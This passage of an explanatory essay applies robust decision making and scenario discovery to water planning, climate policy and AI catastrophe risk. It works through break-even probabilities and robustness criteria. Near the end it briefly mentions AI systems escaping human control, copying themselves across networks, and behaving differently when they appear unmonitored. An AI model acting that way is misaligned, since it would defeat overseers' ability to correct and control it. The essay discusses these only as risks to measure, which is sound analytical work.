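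The last step is to compare the gains and drawbacks of each version. MEDIATION's *Robust Decision Making*, a briefing from a European project on climate adaptation, highlights a middle course that eliminated more than 80% of the high-cost outcomes. The agency would expand groundwater storage and speed up recycling immediately, but wait for signs of a shortage before investing in the rest. It expected local water to be cheaper than imports, so it did not expect the extra cost that acting early often brings. The drawbacks were the staff time and political goodwill required, which the model left out.

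The agency used the results to promote its existing plan to partner organisations and to argue for more ambitious measures. The agency itself had suggested the extra measures, so the change was modest, but the analysis gave it a better idea of which ones could wait.

MEDIATION also describes a study by Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme of a 25-year water plan for one of the driest parts of England. The plan largely held up because its designers had already used one of the drier climate models. However, Dessai and Hulme mostly varied one uncertainty at a time, and a brief look at extreme combinations suggested that the area would need more investment. In the Inland Empire, varying one condition at a time could have missed the problem altogether, because the high costs depended on three conditions occurring together.

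### How scenario discovery works

With two or three uncertainties, analysts can often find the conditions in which a plan fails by looking at a chart. With more, they use scenario discovery, a computer search for simple conditions that separate the runs in which the plan fails from those in which it succeeds. The most common algorithm for this is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM).

Each run is a point in a space with one dimension for each uncertain input. PRIM starts with a box around all the points. It tries cutting a thin slice off each side, such as the 10% of runs with the most rain, and makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs. It then repeats this on the smaller box. The method is "patient" because each slice is thin, which limits the damage from a poor early cut. At the end, it checks whether putting any slices back would improve the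 result.

After each cut, the program records two figures:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

Smaller boxes usually have higher density but lower coverage. The analyst looks at the whole sequence of boxes and picks one that balances the two well and has few enough conditions for people to understand.

The EMA Workbench software tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* works through an example from an energy study by Ben Bryant and Robert Lempert. The data contain 882 runs with nine uncertain inputs, and 89 runs have the outcome of interest. The table shows four boxes from the example.

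| Box | Conditions | Runs inside | Runs of interest inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% |
| Chosen by the analysts | 4 | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| Chosen box after removing one condition | 3 | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |
| End of cutting | 6 | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |

The final box contains only runs of interest, but it misses almost half of them and needs six conditions, so the analysts preferred an earlier box with four. To check it, the program repeated the search on ten random samples of the data. Three conditions appeared every time: a limited supply of biomass, demand that responded little to price, and a high price for extra biomass. The fourth, a high cost for fuel made from plant fibre, appeared nine times out of ten, but a significance test suggested its contribution could be due to chance. The tutorial therefore drops it, which slightly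 lowers the density.

The outcome of interest occurred in 72% of the runs that met the three remaining conditions and in only 2.7% of the others. The three conditions are a useful summary, but they leave out 21 of the 89 runs where it occurred, so a planner who prepared only for them would be unprepared for nearly a quarter of the cases. The program searched for a second box to describe those 21 runs and found none that was good enough.

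### Where the search can go wrong

Each side of a PRIM box sets a limit on a single input, so a box can represent "low supply and high demand" but not "demand higher than supply", which depends on the difference between the two. In *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) tested PRIM on artificial data in which the region of interest was a rectangle rotated 45 degrees. The box they selected had 79% coverage and 80% density, with visible errors at the corners. A method based on decision trees reached 86% density, but it needed three boxes and its coverage fell to 70%. A third method, which could make diagonal cuts, did slightly better than PRIM on both measures but produced rules that were much harder to read. They concluded that PRIM is still the best choice, although the field has no good measure of how easy a result is to interpret.

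Analysts can also rotate the data first, so that a single condition applies to a combination of inputs. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) found in experiments that users liked the resulting gains in accuracy and simplicity, but mainly when the combined inputs were similar in concept. For example, a condition that combines rainfall and interest rates may be hard for a water manager to interpret, even if it fits the data well.

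PRIM also chooses the best cut available at each step without looking ahead. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016) point out in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes* that this kind of search can settle on a result that no small change would improve, even though a much better one exists. They combined the boxes from many randomly altered versions of the data to reduce the problem. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2015) changed the rule for choosing cuts, and their version is now the default in the most widely used software.

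A search can't find much if the runs are too thinly spread. Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*, use a simple measure of this:

sampling density = (number of runs)<sup>1 ÷ number of inputs</sup>

With nine inputs, 882 runs are about as dense as a grid with 2.1 values per input. Torres Lahoz and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 1.5 to 3 values per input, which is a matter of judgement. They also propose adding runs inside the box and near its edges, where extra information is most useful.

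The choice of ranges is a more serious problem because no algorithm can correct it. Suppose a plan fails whenever rainfall drops by more than 10%, and the analyst tests evenly spaced drops. The plan fails in half the runs if the drops range from 0% to 20%, and in three-quarters if they range from 0% to 40%. If the range stops at 8%, the plan never fails and appears safe. A very wide range can also mislead, since adding many far-fetched futures can make a sensible plan look fragile. The most reliable part of the result is the 10% threshold, which the analyst finds only if the range extends past it.

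### Signposts and triggers on the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet of water a year equally between the upstream and downstream American states, and a later treaty allots Mexico another 1.5 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.) Since 2000, long periods of low flow have depleted the river's two largest reservoirs, Lake Mead and Lake Powell.

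In 2010 the seven states that share the Colorado River began studying its future with the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's dams. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) explains that the river is a case of deep uncertainty because the drought had been unexpectedly long and severe, projections of flow and demand varied widely, and the people who depended on the river had conflicting priorities.

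The study combined six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules with river flows based on historical records, reconstructions of the distant past and climate models. This produced 23,508 futures, each running to 2060. It tested whether the upstream states would deliver at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year on a ten-year average, and whether Lake Mead would stay above 1,000 feet.

Existing management failed in many of these futures. Lake Mead was vulnerable if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and flow also averaged below 13 million during an eight-year drought. The historical record already contained such conditions. In the climate projections, which were all at least 2°F warmer, they could occur even with slightly more rain and snow than in the past. The upstream states' main vulnerability appeared only in the climate projections, so a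 test against past flows alone would have missed it.

The planners responded with adaptive plans, which specify how to change course as well as what to do first. Such a plan has signposts to watch, trigger values at which to act, and actions prepared in advance. The study's four plans drew on projects such as desalination, wastewater reuse and water conservation on farms. The planners ranked the projects by cost-effectiveness instead of giving each one a start date. The signposts were the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the river's flow over the previous five years. Whenever these fell below their trigger values in a simulation, the next project on the list began.

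When flows were declining, the two plans that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A plan that favoured environmental projects cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well. The study showed this trade-off clearly, but the states still had to decide how much protection was worth paying for.

Evan Bloom, a researcher at RAND's graduate school, later tested different trigger values. Early triggers prevented more failures but also led to a wider range of costs. Among the fixed plans, continuing existing management performed poorly in dry futures, and building everything at once was wasteful in wet ones. The adaptive plans did reasonably well in both, although some still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

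A trigger also has to allow time for the response. Suppose a lake is falling by 10 feet a year and a new water project takes five years to build. To keep the lake above 1,000 feet, planners have to start building when it is at 1,050 feet or higher. If the project takes ten years, the trigger has to be at least 1,100 feet, and planners will more often start a project when the lake would have recovered without it.

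Planners who rely on signposts can take a long time to learn which kind of future they are in. Bloom simulated a planner who initially gave a 50% chance to declining flows, 25% to severely declining flows and 25% to everything else. In the simulation, flows were severely declining. By 2040 the planner had ruled out everything except the two kinds of decline, but still wasn't certain which one was happening.

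Some futures were too dry for any of the plans to work. Bloom calculated that if the chance of a severe decline reached about 30%, the study's projects would probably not be enough and the region would need bigger changes, such as new pricing or water markets. As with Boston's reservoirs, planners only had to judge whether the chance was above or below that threshold.

After the study, the states and the Bureau of Reclamation went ahead with projects that had low regret. Regret is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done in that future. The bureau continued to use the approach in a draft environmental impact statement on how to run the river after the current rules expire in 2026, where it ranks options by how often they reach a given level of performance across many simulated flows. The bureau distinguishes these frequencies from risk,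 because the simulations deliberately cover a very broad set of conditions and the results are for comparing options, not for estimating the chance of success.

### A climate policy with less reliable models

Analysts can simulate reservoirs fairly well, but climate policy also depends on how businesses, consumers and technologies will respond. Edmundo Molina-Perez, also at RAND's graduate school, used RDM in 2016 to study how carbon taxes and subsidies could help clean energy replace fossil fuels. He tested seven policies across 3,600 futures, which combined 12 versions of the climate's response to emissions with 300 sets of assumptions about technology.

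A policy failed if global warming exceeded 2°C by 2100. Molina-Perez also set an arbitrary 10% limit on costs. Taxes and subsidies that richer and poorer regions adopted separately were more likely to meet the temperature target if the climate wasn't very sensitive to emissions. In most groups of futures in which clean technology spread relatively slowly to emerging economies, no policy met both the temperature target and the cost limit.

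No single policy did well everywhere, so he designed an adaptive one. Both regions begin with carbon taxes, which push research towards clean energy and raise money for later programmes. Their next steps depend on the climate and on how clean technology develops. For example, if research into clean energy is productive and the technology spreads easily, each region can run its own subsidies. If the technology spreads slowly, they need joint funding through the Green Climate Fund, which supports clean energy in developing countries. This academic study shows how governments could plan, but it isn't evidence that any government changed its policy as a result.

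In an earlier RAND study of similar policies, David Robalino and Robert Lempert did more to challenge their own conclusion. They compared carbon taxes alone with a combination of taxes and subsidies for clean technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they accepted only futures that reproduced the world's economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000. They kept 1,611 varied futures, whose emissions for the middle of the 21st century still differed by up to a factor of ten.

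The combination usually did better, except when climate damage was low or few obstacles discouraged businesses from adopting new technology. Robalino and Lempert presented this on a chart with the probability of high climate damage on one axis and the probability of serious obstacles on the other. Readers could find their own estimates on the chart and see which policy would do better.

The 1,611 runs with 30 inputs have a sampling density of only about 1.3 by the measure described above, so much of the space was unexplored. The main comparison also examined only a few of the inputs closely. Robalino and Lempert therefore had a computer search more widely for plausible futures that would contradict their conclusion. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. This strengthens the evidence from the original runs, although the search could consider only futures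 the model could produce.

### Whether the methods improve decisions

RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* reports that the district has used methods for deep uncertainty to test its long-term plans since 2010. A group of ten large American water utilities recommends these methods as best practice. This is evidence that planners value them, though perhaps partly because a sophisticated analysis makes it easier to defend a plan they already prefer.

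Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) ran a more direct test in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. They asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and an uncertain future. Some used a tool that presented scenarios, and others used one that presented forecasts. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but those who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose strategies that did well across the whole range of futures. They appeared to do so largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

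So the presentation can change what people choose, but not always for the better. Paying more attention to the worst case is sensible if people had been ignoring a realistic danger, but it could also lead them to spend heavily on preventing something very unlikely. Scenarios without probabilities give them little help in telling which situation they are in.

Parker and colleagues also interviewed experts about scenarios found by computer search and traditional scenarios written by people. The experts found the traditional ones easier to understand and more useful for deciding what a study should cover, but thought the computer-generated ones contained more relevant information and were better for comparing options. An organisation may therefore need written scenarios to open the discussion and scenario discovery once it has specific plans to test.

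Good analysis can also have no effect on policy. The European Environment Agency's review *Looking back on looking forward* found that even well-made scenarios can fail if they contain irrelevant information, lack support from the people involved or have no secure place in the organisation. It also found too little research on what makes scenarios effective. More recent work has done more to improve the software than to show whether it leads to better decisions. For example, the 2026 evaluation by ter Horst and colleagues measures how well algorithms recover known shapes, but not whether planners choose better policies with them.

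The methods can also require a lot of computing and modelling work. The Colorado simulations ran for months on two computer clusters, though by late 2014 a more powerful computer could do equivalent work during a workshop's lunch break. Even with faster computers, building a credible model takes resources that many organisations lack, which puts RDM out of their reach. Torres Lahoz and colleagues consider adaptive plans perhaps the most attractive response to deep uncertainty but warn that they are often infeasible to design.

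A convincing test of RDM would compare later costs and shortages at agencies that used it with those at similar agencies that didn't. The test would take decades and would have to include serious droughts, because preparing for drought can look like a waste of money until one comes. Existing evidence gives good reason to use RDM to find weaknesses in a plan, but much less reason to assume that a plan designed with it will turn out better.

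### What AI forecasters lack

Water planners have advantages over people trying to apply the same methods to AI catastrophe. Their models rest on physical facts, such as the fact that a reservoir can't release more water than it holds. They can check simulated flows against decades of measurements and evidence about earlier centuries. The six-step argument has no comparable model behind it, and it leaves out how a particular action by a developer or government would change the probability of catastrophe.

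Failure is also easier to observe in water planning. A falling lake gives years of warning, and everyone can read the same gauge. An agency that runs short can often buy expensive water and improve its plan before the next drought. With AI, smaller incidents may give warning, but people disagree about what they mean. In the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and concerned experts, answering even one of the best questions they found would have barely narrowed their disagreement. After a permanent loss of human control, nobody could revise the plan, so its triggers would have to work beforehand.

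RDM doesn't require everything that water planners have. The climate studies showed which assumptions favoured which policy, even though nobody could check their models' long-range predictions. People can also use RDM without agreeing on a probability, but they need a definition of failure, some policies to compare, and a model of how each policy affects the outcome. For AI, the model is the hardest of these to supply. Carlsmith's premises don't include any policies, so testing a policy against them requires assuming how much it would change the credence in each premise, then varying that assumption as widely as the credences themselves.

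## Finding the conditions under which a costly AI policy pays off

Researchers can describe an AI catastrophe in great detail without making it much easier to choose a policy. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, points out that few methods exist for assigning probabilities to such scenarios, which makes it hard to set risk thresholds or compare policies. Planners can avoid part of the problem by starting with a policy and working out how high the risk would have to be to justify the policy's cost.

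### The break-even probability

Suppose a policy costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy something worth L. If the risk without the policy is R, the expected benefit is R × r × L. This exceeds the cost when

R > C ÷ (r × L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If a policy cost 1% of what a catastrophe would destroy and halved the risk, it would break even at a probability of 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 2%. The variable r is the relative reduction in risk, so a policy that lowers the risk from 10% to 5% has an r of 50%, not 5%.

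In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart use the same four quantities to calculate how many terrorist attacks a security measure would have to prevent to justify its cost.

The formula also gives the smallest effect that would justify the cost at a given level of risk. At Carlsmith's estimate of 5.1%, a policy costing 1% of the loss has to cut the risk by almost a fifth to break even. At the superforecasters' direct estimate of 1%, it would have to eliminate the risk.

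A policy that cost 1% of the loss from a catastrophe would be enormously expensive. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, values an average American's remaining life at about 180 times annual consumption per person, using the $10 million per life standard in American safety policy. If a catastrophe killed everyone, 1% of the loss would be 1.8 years of everyone's consumption, or 18% of consumption every year for a decade. A policy that cost 1% of consumption a year for a decade would cost only about 0.06% of the loss. If it halved the risk, it would break even when the probability of catastrophe without the policy was about 0.11%.

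These figures ignore future generations and any growth that AI might bring, both of which would increase the loss. Growiec and Prettner assume that safe AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year. In their model, society should give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if initial misalignment and a later failure to correct an AI system's goals each have only a 1% probability. However, the loss could be smaller than Jones's figure implies if AI permanently disempowered people but left them alive and comfortable. The cheaper policy would be worth its cost at almost any published estimate of the risk, so the expensive one is more useful for testing where people's disagreements matter.

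### Twenty-seven cases

The following illustrative calculations keep timelines, incentives and catastrophe at Carlsmith's values, which multiply to 0.494, and combine three values for each of the other premises. These three values roughly span the answers of the superforecasters and of Carlsmith's reviewers other than Thorstad. The table shows the total risk in each case, in bold where it exceeds 2% and the invented policy is therefore worthwhile.

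| Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Risk if disempowerment is 5% | Risk if it is 40% | Risk if it is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 0.04% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 15% | 50% | 0.2% | 1.5% | **3.5%** |
| 15% | 90% | 0.3% | **2.7%** | **6.3%** |
| 40% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.5% | **4.0%** | **9.4%** |
| 40% | 90% | 0.9% | **7.1%** | **16.9%** |
| 75% | 10% | 0.2% | 1.5% | **3.5%** |
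| 75% | 50% | 0.9% | **7.4%** | **17.6%** |
| 75% | 90% | 1.7% | **13.3%** | **31.7%** |

The policy is worthwhile in 12 of the 27 cases. With so few cases, scenario discovery can be done by hand, by repeatedly removing whichever slice of cases leaves the policy worthwhile in the highest share of the rest.

| Conditions | Cases inside | Cases where the policy pays | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
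| None | 27 | 12 | 100% | 44% |
| Disempowerment at least 40% | 18 | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Also high-impact failures at least 50% | 12 | 11 | 92% | 92% |
| Also alignment difficulty at least 40% | 8 | 8 | 67% | 100% |

The condition on disempowerment does not reduce coverage. If the probability of disempowerment is only 5%, the risk stays below 2% even with the highest values for alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. Someone who is confident that people would regain control after a disaster can therefore reject this policy without settling how hard alignment is, provided they accept Carlsmith's values for the fixed premises.

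Requiring high-impact failures of at least 50% removes five cases where the policy doesn't pay off and one where it does. In that one case, alignment difficulty is 75%, high-impact failures 10% and disempowerment 95%, which is close to the view of Anonymous 1, the reviewer who expected early corrections. A planner who relied on the two conditions would wrongly tell this reviewer that the policy isn't worth its cost.

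The condition on alignment difficulty is harder to defend. It removes the one remaining case where the policy doesn't pay off, but also three where it does because high-impact failures, disempowerment or both are at their highest values. Raising the minimum for high-impact failures to 90%, or for disempowerment to 95%, would also bring density to 100%, although each would keep only six cases, compared with eight under the alignment condition. In these results, the policy can pay off when alignment difficulty is low, but only if at least one of the other two premises is very likely. The box with two conditions is therefore the better summary for this policy.

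Now suppose a second invented policy costs the same but cuts the risk by only a fifth. It breaks even at a risk of 0.01 ÷ 0.2, or 5%, and pays off in eight of the 27 cases. The box with two conditions still contains all eight, but they make up only two-thirds of its 12 cases. The condition on alignment difficulty is now worth adding, because it narrows the box to eight cases and the policy pays off in seven of them, so coverage and density are both 7/8. The smaller box wrongly includes the case in which all three premises have their middle values, where the risk is 4%, and leaves out the case with easy alignment but the highest values for the other two, where the risk is 6.3%.

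The weaker policy is therefore worth its cost only if more goes wrong. Jones found something similar in a model of how much society should spend to reduce AI risk. Spending nothing was best mainly when the risk was low and the ways of reducing it were ineffective. With Jones's main assumptions, a 1% risk justified heavy spending, but a 0.1% risk justified none. The best amount to spend would also fall to zero if spending were five times less effective.

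### How likely the region has to be

A planner can't decide whether to adopt the policy from a box alone, because the decision also depends on how likely the conditions in the box are. Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018) show how to take that likelihood into account in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*. They asked whether the Port of Los Angeles should protect a container terminal against extreme flooding at its next upgrade. Protection would add 1% to the cost of the upgrade. Without it, frequent flooding could force the port to replace the terminal early.

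They ran 500 combinations of five uncertain inputs, and protection paid off in 173 of them. It was likely to pay off if the sea soon began to rise rapidly, the terminal remained in use for more than 50 years, and short-term swings in sea level became considerably larger. All three conditions held in 63% of the cases where protection paid off (coverage), and protection paid off in 96% of the cases where all three held (density).

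Sriver and colleagues then calculated that protection would be worthwhile on average if the probability of all the conditions occurring together was at least about 7%. They assessed the evidence for each condition separately. Two sets of sea-level projections put the probability of a sufficiently rapid rise at 14% and 16%. To reach 7% overall, the port would have to give each of the other conditions a probability of about 67%. But none of its terminals had ever lasted as long as the conditions required, and the necessary change in sea-level swings was at the high end of the scientific evidence. The port could therefore reasonably decline to protect the terminal, although an extended analysis found that protection might be worthwhile at one of four facilities. A conventional analysis with a probability for every input led to the same advice.

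The same calculation works for the AI policies. Let p be the probability that the right values for the premises lie inside a box. The policy breaks even when

p × (average risk inside) + (1 − p) × (average risk outside) = break-even probability

For the policy that halves the risk, the average risk is 10.1% inside the box with two conditions and 0.9% outside it. The policy is worth adopting if p, the probability that the conditions hold, is at least 12%. For the weaker policy and the box with three conditions, the average risk is 13.4% inside and 1.4% outside, and p has to be at least 30%. So a planner can doubt that the conditions hold and still have good reason to adopt either policy.

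These thresholds depend on the assumption that all cases inside each box are equally likely, as are all cases outside it, so the most extreme cases affect them strongly. If a planner rules out the cases where disempowerment is 95%, the threshold for the stronger policy rises from 12% to 26%. Sriver and colleagues warn that their 7% threshold would also rise if the futures with the largest savings were less likely than the others.

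The port's conditions are also easier to interpret, because people can eventually observe whether a terminal stays in use for more than 50 years. The AI condition is that the credence in disempowerment is at least 40%, and no future observation will show whether 40% was correct. p is most practically read as the planner's probability that much better evidence would lead a sensible person to credences inside the box.

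### What the share of cases means

The stronger policy is worthwhile in 44% of the 27 cases, but, as with the Inland Empire's water plan, that share isn't a probability. Even if the cases were equally likely, it would be a poor guide to the decision. The average risk across the cases is 5%, more than twice the break-even probability, so the policy's benefits in the high-risk cases would outweigh its losses in the others, making it worthwhile on average.

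Jones's simulations show how much such shares depend on the chosen ranges. In 10 million random draws, with the risk assumed to be anywhere from 0% to 2%, spending nothing was best in 33%. Raising the assumed upper limit to 10% reduced this share to 13%.

Many planners treat the cases as equally likely at first and judge their likelihood later, often together with the people affected. DMDU Society's *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020) calls this approach a cornerstone of the field but discusses evidence that treating cases as equally likely may not be neutral. The evidence comes from *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, a study of water users in the Colorado River Basin. It compared futures centred on recent history, futures from climate projections, futures from reconstructions of the distant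 past, and a broad sample spanning them all. The choice of futures affected which uncertainties seemed most important and which users seemed best protected. *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)* therefore proposes testing how conclusions change under many sets of unequal probabilities.

### How the assumptions shape the boxes

In the AI example, disempowerment appears first partly because its range is the widest. The minimum of 40% also comes from the grid, which has no values between 5% and 40%. With Carlsmith's credences for the other premises, the stronger policy is worthwhile as long as disempowerment is above about 16%. The grid omits Aschenbrenner's 20% and Garfinkel's 30% for that premise.

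This model is simple enough to have an exact rule. The policy is worthwhile whenever the credences in alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment multiply to more than about 4%. A box can only approximate this rule, because each side limits the credence in one premise at a time. It still shows which disagreements can change the decision, but a planner who already has credences for all the premises should multiply them instead.

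The boxes can also be compared with the ten complete sets of answers discussed earlier, from Carlsmith, eight of his reviewers and the superforecasters. These include each respondent's own values for timelines, incentives and catastrophe. The stronger policy pays off under seven of the ten sets. The box with two conditions contains five of those seven and none of the other three. It misses Anonymous 1 and Tarsney, who gave high-impact failures probabilities of 10% and 40%. For the weaker policy, the box with three conditions classifies all ten correctly. This is encouraging but not an independent test, because the same answers guided the choice of ranges.

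If the probabilities of the fixed premises on timelines and incentives rise to 100%, as recent progress might suggest, the stronger policy pays off in 16 cases instead of 12. It pays off in every case in the box with two conditions, but also in four cases outside it, so the box's coverage falls to 75%. In one of those four, disempowerment is set at only 5%, so confidence that people would regain control is no longer enough to reject the policy.

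The grid also combines every value of one premise with every value of the others, even though high-impact failures and disempowerment both depend on how people respond to warnings. If these two premises always take their low, middle or high values together, only nine cases remain. The policy pays off in five of them, and a minimum on one premise selects exactly the same cases as a minimum on the other. A planner then can't tell from the box which premise matters, and should probably look for evidence about their common cause. Linking the premises also raises the average risk across the cases from 5% to 7.6%.

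The most questionable assumption is that a policy cuts the risk by the same fraction in every case. For example, funding for alignment research might help a lot if alignment is fairly easy and very little if it is nearly impossible. Suppose the policy halves the risk when alignment difficulty is 15% or 40% but cuts the risk by only a tenth when difficulty is 75%. The policy then pays off in ten cases, all in the box with two conditions. Requiring a difficulty of at least 40% leaves eight cases in the box, and the policy pays off in seven of them. Requiring at most 40% gives the same result. The box no longer shows whether the policy works better when alignment is hard or when it is easy, so planners need to vary the policy's effect too.

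### Which observations would help

A planner who isn't sure whether the conditions hold can look for evidence, but weak evidence won't change the decision. Suppose a planner gives the box with two conditions a probability of 30%, and the stronger policy needs only 12%. To bring the probability below 12%, an observation would have to be about three times as likely if the conditions are false as if they are true. A planner who starts at 5% would need evidence about two and a half times as likely if the conditions are true as if they are false to justify the stronger policy.

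The most relevant evidence about disempowerment is how well people can regain control of an AI system that has escaped their control. Governments and companies could run exercises in which operators have to find and remove every copy of an AI system from a large network, or keep essential services running after switching AI systems off. Repeated failures would raise the credence in disempowerment more than successes would lower it, because a future system could be much better at resisting than any system in the exercises.

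The number of small incidents is a poor measure of the risk of high-impact failures. It could rise because systems are becoming more dangerous, because companies are using more of them, or because investigators are getting better at catching problems. Tracking how long developers take to correct a dangerous behaviour, and whether it returns in later models, would be more informative. Fast, lasting repairs would support Anonymous 1's optimism about early correction, while the return of the same failure at a larger scale would count against it.

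Evidence about alignment difficulty is more useful for deciding on the weaker policy than on the stronger one. In the box with two conditions, the weaker policy is worthwhile in 67% of cases, rising to 88% when alignment difficulty is at least 40%. The stronger policy is already worthwhile in 92% of cases in that box, so learning that alignment is this difficult is less likely to change a decision about it. Useful tests would compare how a system behaves under evaluation with how it behaves in ordinary use, especially when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it.

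Waiting for certainty about high-impact failures would be dangerous. Once misaligned systems have caused a trillion dollars of damage, the first four premises are true, and only disempowerment and catastrophe remain uncertain. Even if the probability of disempowerment is only 5%, the remaining risk is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 4.8%. A policy that could still halve that risk at the same cost would be worth its cost at every value in the grid, but by then the policy might no longer be able to halve the risk.

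## How different robustness criteria rank the same policies

A break-even calculation compares one policy with doing nothing. When there are several policies, each often does best in some futures and badly in others, so planners need a robustness criterion, a rule for ranking policies by their results across many futures. The best-known criteria don't require estimates of how likely each future is, but they can rank the same policies in opposite orders.

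### Three invented policies

The following illustration uses invented costs and effects. A catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, so a 5% risk is an expected loss of 5. The percentage risk of catastrophe if nobody acts is p.

- Doing nothing loses p.
- A light policy costs 0.01 and removes a tenth of the risk, so it loses 0.9p + 0.01.
- A heavy policy costs 1 and halves the risk if it works, so it loses 0.5p + 1. If it backfires, perhaps by driving AI development to less careful organisations, it raises the risk by a tenth and loses 1.1p + 1.

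Suppose p could be 0.2, 5 or 44 percent. These are roughly the products of the credences that the superforecasters, Carlsmith and Kokotajlo gave for the six premises. The heavy policy could work or backfire at each level of risk, which makes six futures. The table shows the smallest loss in each future in bold.

| Risk if nobody acts | Heavy policy | Loss from doing nothing | Loss from light policy | Loss from heavy policy |
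|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Works | 0.2 | **0.19** | 1.1 |
| 0.2% | Backfires | 0.2 | **0.19** | 1.22 |
| 5% | Works | 5 | 4.51 | **3.5** |
| 5% | Backfires | 5 | **4.51** | 6.5 |
| 44% | Works | 44 | 39.61 | **23** |
| 44% | Backfires | 44 | **39.61** | 49.4 |

The light policy beats doing nothing in every future. Choosing between the light and heavy policies is harder, because each beats the other in some futures.

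### Five ways to score them

In the formulas below, L(a, s) is the loss from policy a in future s, and n is the number of futures.

- **Smallest worst loss:** choose the policy with the lowest value of max<sub>s</sub> L(a, s), its largest loss in any future.
- **Smallest worst regret:** first calculate the regret in each future, R(a, s) = L(a, s) − min<sub>b</sub> L(b, s), where b ranges over all the policies. Then choose the policy with the lowest value of max<sub>s</sub> R(a, s).
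- **Hurwicz weighting**, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz: choose the policy with the lowest value of w × (worst loss) + (1 − w) × (best loss). The weight w runs from 0 for a complete optimist to 1 for a complete pessimist.
- **Equal weighting:** choose the policy with the lowest average loss, (1 ÷ n) × Σ<sub>s</sub> L(a, s).
- **Satisficing:** set a target T and choose the policy that meets it in the largest share of futures, (number of futures where L(a, s) ≤ T) ÷ n.

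| Criterion | Doing nothing | Light policy | Heavy policy | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst loss | 44 | 39.61 | 49.4 | Light |
| Worst regret | 21 | 16.61 | 9.79 | Heavy |
| Hurwicz score with w = 0.5 | 22.1 | 19.9 | 25.25 | Light |
| Average loss | 16.4 | 14.77 | 14.12 | Heavy |
| Futures with a loss of at most 4 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | Heavy |
| Futures with a loss of at most 5 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | Tie between the other two |

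The heavy policy has the largest worst loss because it could backfire when the risk is already 44%. Its regret in that future is only 9.79, since the light policy would have lost 39.61. The light policy's worst regret is 16.61, which occurs in the future where the risk is 44% and the heavy policy would have reduced the loss by that amount.

Hurwicz weighting ranks the heavy policy last at any weight, because its best and worst losses are both higher than those of the other two policies. Its largest benefit is cutting a loss from 44 to 23, but this doesn't affect its score because 23 is neither its best nor its worst result. The software documented in *rapid.robustness.metrics package* sets the weight, w, to 0.5 by default, which could determine the ranking in many problems but doesn't affect the heavy policy's last place here.

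Equal weighting uses probabilities, although it is nominally a way to avoid them. It gives each level of risk a probability of one in three and the heavy policy an even chance of backfiring, then calculates expected loss. If the three levels of risk remain equally likely, the heavy policy has the lowest expected loss as long as its chance of backfiring is below about 57%.

The ranking under satisficing is very sensitive to the target. With a target of 4, the heavy policy does best because its loss can be as low as 3.5 when the risk is 5%, while the light policy just misses with 4.51. With a target of 5, doing nothing and the light policy both pass in the two futures with a 5% risk, but the heavy policy still fails if it backfires. The heavy policy is ahead again with a target of 25, which it meets in five of the six futures. With a target of 40, the light policy passes in all six. Satisficing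 also treats a narrow miss the same as a disastrous one.

In *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a university lecture on climate risk, Doss-Gollin (2026) finds a similar split among dikes of three heights. The table shows their net benefits in millions of dollars.

| Dike | Low sea-level rise | Medium rise | High rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 2 | −6 |
| Medium | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| High | −2 | 3 | 8 |

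The medium dike has the least bad worst result and the smallest worst regret, but the high dike has the best average. The low dike ranks first only when we compare the dikes' best results. Worst result and worst regret agree here, unlike in the AI example, because the medium dike does tolerably well in every case. Doss-Gollin also warns that a design can score well on robustness without ever being the best choice. For example, a dike with a net benefit of 2 in all three cases would have a better worst result than any of the other dikes.

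Worst regret also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose we add a fourth AI policy that eliminates the risk at a cost of 25. Its worst regret is 24.81, so a planner using this criterion would reject it. But in the future where the heavy policy backfires at a 44% risk, the best available loss is now 25 instead of 39.61. This raises the heavy policy's worst regret from 9.79 to 24.4, while the light policy's stays at 16.61. The light policy now ranks first, and the heavy policy ranks below doing nothing. Anyone who can add an option to the list can therefore change the recommendation, even if nobody would choose that option. A planner using worst regret should check whether adding or removing plausible alternatives changes the ranking.

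### How the most pessimistic future decides the ranking

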